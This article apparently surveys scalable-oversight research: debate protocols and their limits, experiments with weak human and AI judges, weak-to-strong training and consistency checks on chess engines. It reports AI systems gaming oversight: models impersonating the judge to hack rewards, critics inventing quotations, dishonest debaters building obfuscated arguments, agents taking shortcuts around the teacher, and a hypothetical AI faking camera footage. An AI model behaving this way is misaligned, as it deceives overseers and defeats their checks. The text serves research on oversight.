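Suppose that the task is to recognise dog breeds and that every husky in the training photos is standing on snow. The instruction "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" fits these photos as well as "it is a husky if the bottom half of the picture is white". If each instruction gives probability 0.9 to the right label on each of 100 photos, each has a log-likelihood of 100 × ln 0.9, or about −10.5. Suppose people give the first instruction a prior probability of 1 in 100 and the second 1 in a million. Adding the logs of these priors gives totals of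 about −15.1 and −24.4, so the first instruction wins because of its prior. People then use it to label some photos of dogs on grass, which means that people, rather than the model, generalise from snow to grass. Developers train the model to imitate those labels on the remaining photos.

In the SmartVault, x might be the AI's actions and the start of a video, and y the rest of the video. The best instructions, z, might include "a 3-volt pulse on wire 12 freezes the picture", because this helps people predict what the camera will show. Anyone who reads that line can answer question 2b. The approach also has an advantage over asking an AI to explain its predictions, because people have to use z to make their own.

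### When people cannot read the instructions

All this assumes people can understand z. Christiano told Filan that the approach is "completely screwed" in general if the instructions have to be text. A network with a billion weights can hold a simulation of how atoms move. The equivalent text would be extremely long and much harder to search for than the weights, and its readers would still have to work out which atoms make up people. Skills are similarly hard to put into text. Instructions for a blind person labelling photos would have to describe how to calculate edges and shapes pixel by pixel.

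The blind person would do much better with a network that already detects ears and tails, plus notes on what each part detects. So z could be an annotated network. But a note such as "neuron 327 indicates dog ears" is itself a claim about internals. If someone marks the part that detects snow as "husky", z predicts the training labels just as well. The mistake is supposed to lower P(z), because people can see that this "husky detector" doesn't depend on ears, tail or coat.

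That works for dogs because people know what huskies look like. Suppose z contains part of the SmartVault's predictor with the note "responds to tampering". The note "responds to pictures that look wrong" would fit the recorded cases equally well. To judge which note is more plausible, people have to answer their original question about that part of the predictor. They could use amplified assistants to evaluate P(z), but amplification was the method that needed supplementing.

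Christiano was at first very excited about imitative generalisation, though he said the case for its feasibility was far from convincing. By the end of 2021 he thought it extended the range of questions people could answer, but not to everything a network can learn.

### Work since 2025

Recent work has mostly revised or avoided the splitting step, and nobody appears to have tested universality experimentally. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) lists amplification among the proposed methods, but the experiments it reviews are about debate.

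*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that people can't keep splitting tasks by hand as they become more complex. It proposes training a stronger AI to divide them into parts that a human-level AI can judge. The stronger AI could divide tasks much better, but overseers would have to trust it not to leave out the part that would expose a problem. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites evidence that splitting questions can make a model's stated reasoning more faithful. It lists two open questions: which tasks can be usefully split, and how to keep the purpose of oversight intact when they are.

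Other proposals require less of the overseer. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people judge critiques of critiques, so they follow one line of dispute instead of solving every subproblem. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticises a strong model's answer. The strong model revises the answer and is then trained to produce such revised answers directly. The critic doesn't have to solve the task or find every error, but it does have to say something useful, and it can't do that if it sees only a false account with no visible flaws.

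*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a method for tasks that do not split easily. Experts in different fields each rule out answers they know are wrong, and training uses these partial labels even though no single expert could verify the right answer. In the SmartVault, a software expert might rule out a hacked camera, and an optics expert might rule out a photograph over the lens. If the experts rule out every trick they know, either nobody tampered with the camera or the AI used a trick none of them knows.

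## How does debate deal with questions the judge cannot check?

Amplification fails when nobody in the tree can answer a subquestion and the person has to guess. Debate adds an opponent that wins by exposing a bad guess. The judge only has to examine the point that the two AI systems still dispute at the end, not the whole argument.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, recommends Alaska, and the other, Bob, recommends Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can add nothing that would change the judge's mind. The judge never hears about beaches or weather, because a debater who switches to another argument loses. If both debaters play as well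 as possible, this single line of argument is evidence about all the arguments they could have had, just as one game between strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better.

### What a limited judge could decide

To find out how far this could go in theory, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They put no limit on the debaters' computing power. What the judge can decide then depends on how many moves the debaters make:

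- Without debaters, the judge simply computes H(q) for a question q. This covers the class of problems called P.
- If Alice may submit evidence x, the answer is "yes" when some x convinces the judge, or ∃x H(q, x). This covers NP.
- If Bob may reply with y, the answer is "yes" when Alice has an x that survives every reply, or ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).
- If the number of moves may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

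The proof uses a standard theorem that turns any PSPACE problem into a formula of the form ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …). Alice chooses the values of the variables that follow an ∃ and Bob chooses those that follow a ∀, so the formula is true exactly when Alice can win whatever Bob does.

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a million. The right answer is 78,498, but Alice says 78,499. She also has to say how many are below 500,000. If she gives the correct number, 41,538, her total implies 36,961 in the upper half, which is one too many. Whatever she says, at least one half must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then divides that half, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge tests to see if it is prime. For numbers up to 2^300, the debate takes about 300 rounds, while the best counting method that Irving and colleagues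 cite would take roughly 2^150 steps.

If Alice claims that no input raises the alarm in the network with 300 binary inputs, the debate needs only one move. Bob names an input, and the judge runs the network on it once. Alice wins if the alarm stays silent.

### Truth as a winning strategy

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka used the same kind of game to explain what truth is. A verifier defends a sentence and a falsifier attacks it. For the sentence "In every layer, some node stood above 3," the falsifier picks a layer, the verifier picks a node in that layer, and they look up its value. The sentence is true if the verifier has a winning strategy, a way of choosing that wins against every choice the falsifier could make. Winning one game proves little, since the falsifier may have picked the only layer with such a node.

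The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* explains that at most one player can have a winning strategy, because otherwise both could win the same game. In some infinite games, neither player has one. But if a game has no draws and must end after a fixed number of moves, one player always has a winning strategy.

A winning strategy can exist without anyone being able to find it. Suppose that exactly one of the 2^300 inputs raises the alarm. Alice's claim that no input raises it is then false, and Bob's winning strategy is to name that input. But if the network's structure offers no shortcut, finding the input would take him longer than the age of the universe. When he gives up, Alice wins with a false claim. The 2018 theorem rules this out only by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

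### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe tests of debate that they ran at OpenAI in late 2019, with people in all the roles. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who found it confusing, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. In a typical problem, they argued over what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. The researchers wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

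In free-form debates, the dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them and distracted from the weak parts of the argument. The researchers therefore made debaters split their arguments into short claims and pursue one at a time. Dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording and later claimed to have meant whatever suited the current round.

Cross-examination was meant to stop debaters from changing what a claim means when it suits them. A debater may question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't tailor the meaning to what came next. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination also expands the class of problems the judge can decide from PSPACE to NEXP.

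But questioning Alice's copy doesn't help if Alice herself doesn't know where her argument goes wrong. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported that dishonest debaters could apparently build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They called these obfuscated arguments, and their recipe is easy to follow in logic. Suppose that Alice wants to defend the false claim that a change to a program is safe. She picks a related statement that neither debater can settle and makes two claims:

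1. The old password function is sound.
2. If the old password function is sound, the change is safe.

Both debaters know that the change is unsafe. If the function is sound, claim 2 is false. If it isn't, claim 1 is false, and claim 2 counts as true because its condition is not met. So Bob knows that exactly one claim is false, but not which one. Alice can defend each claim by splitting it in the same way, using another unsettled statement, which gives four claims with still only one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and Bob can do no better than pick one at random.

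Bob can honestly tell the judge only that each claim has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater attacking a *correct* argument with 1,024 steps would say the same thing. Honest arguments in the experiments were long, reaching around 30 claims before the debaters had worked out half of each one. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure about a single step to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

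Greater skill wouldn't necessarily help Bob. Computers can quickly show that a number with hundreds of digits isn't prime, without finding its factors. Alice can falsely claim that such a number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and say that none of the ranges contains one. To show which range she is wrong about, Bob would have to find a factor, and RSA encryption depends on this being infeasible. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because Bob could explain to the judge that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. But in physics, an expert may have only a feeling that an approach is getting messy, which is hard to justify to a layperson.

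They concluded that if the debaters have only polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions that someone could check in about that much time. Such conclusions make up the class MA, which most theorists believe is far smaller than PSPACE. Amplification has the same weakness, because a person may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer.

### Writing out the whole argument

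Later protocols avoid obfuscated arguments by restricting which arguments count. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, which appeared at a conference in 2024, require the complete argument. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of her argument in a form that a person could judge.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
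3. The judge checks only that step, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

Bob can find a mistake because he only has to go down the list and predict how a person would judge each step. The honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to work through the argument once, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The method would suit legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A more elaborate version allows for human answers that vary between occasions.

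The protocol assumes that Alice can write out the whole argument, which may be impossible even when she knows the answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes models that have learned shortcuts, each of which replaces many steps that a person could follow. If Alice's own reasoning takes a thousand steps and each stands for a million human-sized ones, she has to write out a billion steps. Letting her write only the thousand and expand the one that Bob disputes would bring back obfuscation, because she could fill the list with claims that neither debater can settle.

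The same post discusses letting Bob test Alice. He could multiply two primes he has chosen and give the product to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate, then ask her which ranges contain a factor. Since he knows the answer, he could catch her if she were only pretending to be able to tell. But for some kinds of problem, it isn't feasible to make up an example with a known answer. It is also unclear what to conclude if Alice says she doesn't know.

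### Betting on the weak point

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give him the job of estimating probabilities:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's number is too high or too low.
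4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until a person judges the last one.

Alice earns a reward when Bob's number is wrong in the direction she named, and the reward grows with the size of the error. In every round but the last, the protocol checks his number against the value implied by his own estimates for the next set of subclaims. In the last round, it checks his number against the human judgement.

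Suppose Alice presents 100 subclaims, of which exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. To get a large reward, Alice would have to pick the false one, but she will probably pick a true one, where Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 1 in 10,000. Bob can keep her rewards low on average with only moderately more computation than she uses.

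Alice can lose even when her argument is correct. If the argument has 100 steps that must all hold, Bob can give each step a 99% chance of being true and still make the conclusion look doubtful. An honest Alice can therefore be sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that if the chance of error in each subclaim is at most ε, the chance of error in the conclusion is at most ρ × ε, for some modest number ρ. Bob can defeat a false argument whether or not it is stable, so the protocol errs on the side of rejecting claims, including true ones for which Alice has no stable argument.

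An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, which three researchers who later joined the work found and fixed by redefining stability. The current guarantee still limits Alice's rewards only on average over many questions, and Bob's strategy has to be fitted to hers. The proof's bound on Bob's work grows as 2^(3q) for q subclaims. With 99 subclaims, this factor is about 2.5 × 10^89, so the guarantee is useful only if Alice splits each claim into a few parts.

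### Checking 99 papers at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on the subject support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she has misreported at least 17 of the 66. Even if Bob doesn't know which ones, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about a quarter, of finding a false report by picking one of the 66 at random.

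In general, Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ. He makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible while ensuring that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. This minimum sum is the argument's *sensitivity*, ρ. For the 99 papers, he gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. He then picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If the conclusion is wrong, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim.

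It may also be hard to judge whether a paper supports the claim. Suppose Alice supports each of 99 reports with 99 pieces of evidence, and each piece of evidence with 99 simple statements that a person can judge. Her argument then rests on 99³ = 970,299 statements. If her claim is false and every split has a sensitivity of about 4, Bob's three random choices reach a false statement at least about once in 4³ = 64 debates. Alice always wins if she is right and her argument meets the limit on sensitivity, so one loss is enough to reject her claim. People therefore need to judge only about 190 statements, one per debate, to have a 95% chance of catching a false claim.

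Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. One misreported paper would overturn her majority, so Bob's chance of finding it is 1 in 50. With three such levels, his chance would be 1 in 125,000. Bob doesn't have to find the error, because the parties agree on a maximum sensitivity beforehand. If he shows that Alice's argument exceeds it, she loses, even if all 50 papers support her.

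Li and colleagues consider this restriction reasonable for questions that rest on fuzzy human judgement, because nobody should trust a conclusion that one mistaken judgement would overturn. It is severe for arguments in which every step must hold, because their sensitivity equals the number of steps. If Alice splits "No input raises the alarm" into one subclaim per input, the sensitivity is 2^300. She would need another argument, such as adding up the positive weights when the network is simple enough.

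For arguments that meet the limit, the guarantee is stronger than prover-estimator debate's. It holds for each question, not just on average, and honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob has to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion, but he never has to solve a subproblem.

### Why black-box judgement sets a limit

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better under the usual assumptions. If every split in an argument of depth d has a sensitivity of at least ρ, being right with probability 1 − ε takes at least (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d questions. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 5%, that is 58 questions. This holds even if Bob honestly helps the judge and both can see the entire argument from the start. With fewer questions, there is always some set of answers that is unlikely to come up, and changing those answers would reverse the conclusion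 without anyone noticing.

The proof requires all the questions at the bottom to be different. It also treats human judgement as a black box, so the only way to learn what a person would say about a statement is to ask them. If the answers follow a pattern that the judge can exploit, the limit no longer applies. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that if the answers come from a low-degree polynomial, a judge can check one AI's claim with a single question and needs no opposing debater. They also show that one AI is enough when a small share of wrong answers would not change the conclusion, though the judge then has to ask more questions. Human judgement is not known to follow such a formula, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read the code behind it.

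### What a verdict means for a claim about internals

For some claims about the inside of an AI system, overseers have the code. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the value of a node in the last layer of a network. They can repeatedly halve the disputed part of the computation until only one multiplication is left, which a calculator can settle. This last step involves no human judgement, so the limit for black boxes doesn't apply. Complexity theorists have long known ways for a weak checker to verify a precisely defined computation with help from a single powerful but untrusted partner. An overseer might as well check a claim about one run by rerunning the network, so debate is more useful for claims about more runs than the overseer can carry out.

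What a verdict shows depends on how the final sub-claim gets settled:

| Final sub-claim | What settles it | What it means if Alice wins with both sides playing perfectly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Node 7 stood at 3.1 on this stored input." | Running the network | The claim is true |
| "Node 7 stood at 3.1 on the request that nobody kept." | Nothing that either debater can show | The judge found Alice's account more plausible |
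| "The model passes most of the 99 tests we agreed on for knowing about the security hole." | Running the tests | The model knows about the hole in the agreed sense |
| "The model believes that this function is unsafe." | The judge's idea of what belief is | The judge would call it a belief after hearing the best arguments on both sides |

Irving and colleagues compare the lost request to a coin toss whose result nobody ever reveals. Two debaters can argue about whether the coin landed heads, but neither can produce evidence that would settle it.

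Hintikka's game ends with a check of the facts, whereas a debate usually ends with a person's judgement. In the theorems, a final answer is correct if it matches that judgement. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the aim of debate as giving an AI the same incentives that it would have if people could judge without limit. The theorems therefore show that a judge can, with little work, reach the conclusion that people would reach by judging every step, but they don't show that this conclusion is true.

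In the SmartVault, the AI may have faked the camera picture to hide a theft, so the true answer can differ from the one that convinces the judge. Suppose Bob knows that a 3-volt pulse on a certain wire freezes the camera. If he can cite recordings in which a clock on the wall stopped right after such a pulse, the judge can look at them, and Bob has a good chance of winning. But if he can't point to any recording that would convince the judge, the judge will probably decide for Alice, who says that the diamond is safe. Training would then reward her for giving the human simulator's answer.

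Sometimes a judge can't check a claim because people don't know enough. With claims about an AI system's beliefs, there may also be no fact to find. If the judge gives a verdict on every possible debate, then a debate about any sentence is a finite game without draws, so one debater always has a winning strategy. This is true even of "Layer 20 is more sincere than layer 19", which has no meaning until someone says what it means for a layer to be sincere. Even perfectly consistent verdicts are therefore no evidence that a claim has a truth value.

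The code-writing model treats a function as unsafe through thousands of separate rules. Alice says the model believes the function is unsafe, and Bob says it doesn't. They agree about every rule and every output, but a representationalist judge will decide for Bob and an interpretationist judge will decide for Alice.

Barnes and Christiano encountered a milder form of this problem in sentences such as "The King of France is bald", which many people hesitate to call either true or false. They let the debaters argue about which of two answers is *better*. This makes it easier to pick a winner, but the better answer may still not be true.

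An overseer could put the same debate before judges with different views of belief. If their verdicts differ even though everyone accepts the same measurements, the remaining disagreement is probably about what the word means. The overseer could also fix a rule in advance, as with the 99 tests in the table. Li and colleagues' protocol requires the parties to agree at the start how subclaims combine into a conclusion. The debate can then establish whether the model meets the rule, but people still have to decide whether the rule is a good definition of knowing.

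Holland, Zhu and Xue found in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can influence what else the judge believes by choosing which true claims to present.

### When the judge is sometimes wrong

The theorems count human answers as correct, so we can learn little from them about ordinary mistakes. Suppose that judges wrongly reject 1% of true final statements. Over the 190 debates about the papers, an honest Alice would have an 85% chance of losing at least once. Overseers could forgive a few losses, but an honest Alice would lose about two debates on average and a dishonest Alice about five, so overseers would often confuse the two. Having several people judge each statement would help with careless mistakes, but it wouldn't help if the same flawless picture fooled all of them.

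Wrong verdicts can do more damage in training. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, note that earlier theory mostly assumed debaters who already know how the judge decides. In their model, the debaters have to learn this from the verdicts and are never told the right answers. Let d be the number of wrong answers that even the best learner may give before it has learned a task from correct verdicts. If k verdicts are wrong, then on some tasks every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. The paper also shows that debaters who work together can always keep the expected number of mistakes to at most 16 × d × k.

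With d = 20 and k = 50, d × k is 1,000. If the learner instead saw an answer after each question, and 50 of those answers were wrong, the standard formula gives roughly 100 mistakes, ignoring constant factors. These figures are worst cases, and the debates people use for training may lead to fewer mistakes.

Lechner and colleagues also constructed a case in which Alice can win every debate with a wrong answer. She can use one of two arguments. The first always leads the judge to the right answer, but if she uses the second, the judge adopts whatever answer Bob gives. Bob can't win when Alice gives the right answer with the first argument, so in his worst case he loses every round whatever he does. Training based only on his worst case therefore gives him no reason to prefer any strategy, and he may end up repeating Alice's answer every time. If Alice happens to start with the wrong answer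 and the second argument, which has a one in four chance, she then keeps winning and never discovers her mistake.

Scoring Bob only on the rounds he could have won solves this problem by giving him a reason to contradict her. Yet in another constructed case, opposed debaters give wrong answers half the time even with this scoring, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. When researchers know the right answers, they can use trials with weak judges to measure how often verdicts are wrong. Nobody can count the wrong verdicts on claims about what a model believes, so overseers would not know how large k is.

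## What have experiments with weak judges shown?

In the standard experiment, researchers pick questions whose answers they already know, hide the answers from the judge, and compare how often the judge is right with and without help. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version. People who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did much better than the assistant did alone or than they did unaided.

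Most debate trials also include *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer the experimenters assign, which is right half the time. This imitates the worst case of training on human feedback, where people can't tell true answers from ones that only sound true. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, having an opponent probably helped them.

### Stories the judge cannot read

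In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had judges answer questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters had read. The debaters were people, many of them from a university debating team, and they could show the judge short passages that the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges' accuracy did not differ between debate and consultancy.

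Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find a difference with AI debaters on the same kind of question. AI judges scored 76% with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% unaided. Human judges scored 88%, 78% and 60% in the same conditions. More persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made them more accurate, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more.

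Hiding the story from the judge may favour debate, since the debaters can pass on text that the judge lacks. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore used nine tasks, some with a hidden text and others, such as mathematics and logic, without one. AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy across the tasks. But when the judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering alone. More persuasive debaters also raised the judges' accuracy less than Khan and colleagues had found.

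### Contested facts

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested 68 judges on claims about COVID-19, using 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven percentage points. A single adviser raised the sceptics' accuracy from 59% to 64% but lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy from 63% to 56%.

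In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a more specific question. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The improvement is real, but with 507 people divided among five conditions, 57.6% is barely distinguishable from chance. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves without having experts check them, so the answer key may contain mistakes.

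| Trial with human judges | Subject | Before or without help | After consultancy | After debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues | Hidden stories, human debaters | Near 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Hidden stories, AI debaters | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | 61% (consultancy), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Science and technology | 51% (consultancy), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

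Judges are about ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy in every row, but their accuracy after debate is much lower in the last two rows. The trials differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. One plausible reason is that a genuine passage from a story can settle a dispute, while judges of contested facts often have to decide which debater's account to believe. The ten-point lead is also less impressive than it looks, because a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat.

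*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people heard from a single persuasive AI, true and false claims were equally persuasive to those who were unsure of the answer. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only to people who were already confident of the truth. The paper also suggests that truth's advantage may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive. Khan's debaters, by contrast, argued for the truth more effectively as they became more persuasive, possibly because the judges also heard an opponent. Few overseers would start out confident of the truth about a model's beliefs, so in a debate they would depend heavily on the opponent.

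### AI judges that are weaker than the debaters

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge that disagreed with the other two gave up a correct answer more often (25.8%) than a wrong one (17.7%). People did better in groups, where accuracy with votes weighted by confidence rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it.

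Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an AI judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second model (the critic) agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Debate helped in three of five combinations of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often stopped checking the solution after receiving the critique. One critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

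Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions before relying on debate. This is sensible for code, but finding out whether the critic beats the judge requires an answer key. An overseer can't run that part of the test on claims about what a model believes.

Oversight seems to get harder as the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared debate with three other oversight games. According to a summary by Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap, but every method's success rate fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

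### Training against a weak judge

The models in these trials had not been trained against their judge. Training gives a model thousands of chances to learn the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

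Without an opponent, the model learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge. 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its solutions. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained the model to act as a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then held up for many more steps. Training directly on the right answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answers. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

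The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Before the researchers limited the length of its critiques, it wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time. When they prevented the judge from reasoning step by step, the critic invented quotations and accused the other side of misreading the problem. Letting the first debater reply made this weakened judge more reliable, though the replies relied partly on capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues think that training on debate will probably teach models to manipulate the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. They also describe a concurrent trial by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate while the critic exploited the judge with baseless objections.

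Kenton's and Elasky's teams both leave open whether their results apply to tasks that a program can't grade. The trials on contested facts are closer to such tasks, but people had still decided the right answers in advance.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong training has no debate. A strong model simply learns from a weaker model's labels, mistakes included. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the procedure that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023:

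1. Train a small model on correct labels and measure its accuracy, W.
2. Train a large model on labels from the small one and measure its accuracy, S.
3. Train the same large model on correct labels instead. Its accuracy, C, is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered is (S − W) / (C − W), where S is the student's score, W is the teacher's score and C is the ceiling. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 85%, the student has recovered 15 of the 25 points, or 0.6 of the gap. A student that copied every one of the teacher's mistakes would recover 0.

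This measure is relevant to whether ordinary training would produce a human simulator, a model that reports what its overseers would believe. A score well above 0 means that the student learned more than how to predict its teacher. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) offers a theory of how this can happen, in which the weak labels draw out features that the strong model learned in earlier training.

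Later results are mixed. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger gains when the two models were closer in size, which is discouraging for people who want to supervise systems far more capable than they are. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers on pictures degraded in 19 ways, and the student did worse than its teacher in 11 of them.

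The most striking success came when AI agents did the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had two people spend a week tuning existing methods to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. The pair's best score was 0.23. Nine Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, but produced no significant improvement when the company tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems.

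The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a score. This let them use the answer key indirectly to guide their search, even though it was absent from the training data. Some agents also found ways to bypass the teacher. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it. The researchers detected and disqualified such entries. Without an answer key, the agents would not have had the scores that led to the 0.97, and the researchers would have had no easy way to tell real progress from a shortcut.

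A high score also doesn't show whether the student can overcome systematic mistakes, such as those labellers make when they all believe a false picture that has no visible flaws.

### Applying the results to claims about internals

The trials covered here measured how well a judge copes with a gap in information or skill when somebody else knows the right answer. None of them tested judges on claims about a model's internals, so applying their results to such claims is an extrapolation, and how risky it is depends on the claim.

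Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. This is good practice for measuring accuracy, but it removes the cases that resemble disputes about belief, where well-informed people disagree or there may be no answer. The judges' 88% accuracy on the remaining questions does not measure how they would handle the excluded ones.

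Khan's debaters had also read the story. A model that argues about its own beliefs may have no comparable access to them, since the best model in Lindsey's experiment noticed only about a fifth of the thoughts inserted into it. The trials are a reasonable guide for a claim about node 7 on a stored input, because the recorded activation could serve as the genuine passage. Nothing can serve that purpose for a claim about belief until people agree on what belief requires. Researchers could run debates about models with planted properties, so that they at least know the correct answers, though the planted properties might not resemble natural ones.

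### Consistency checks on chess engines

When nobody knows the right answer, an overseer can still check whether a model's answers contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) starts with a rule that people can verify, which says how the correct answers for several inputs must be related if the inputs are related in a certain way. A model that breaks the rule is wrong about at least one of the inputs, though the check doesn't show which.

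They applied this to Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. Leela rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and no human expert can say whether a rating of 0.3 is correct. But even a beginner knows that a position keeps its value if the two players swap sides. Its value also stays the same after a player makes the only legal move.

| Change that should leave the rating the same | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
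| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move that Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because White could force checkmate. Letting Leela examine eight times as many continuations reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A search that evolved awkward positions found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling did. Stockfish, another superhuman engine, also failed every type of consistency check in some positions.

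Passing the checks would not have shown that Leela's ratings were right, because an engine that rated every position 0 would also pass all four. Fluri and colleagues warn that finding no contradiction does not mean there are no errors. Their tests of GPT-4's forecasts also suggest that a model can improve on one check without becoming more consistent in general. When they instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, serious contradictions between the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but contradictions between differently worded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

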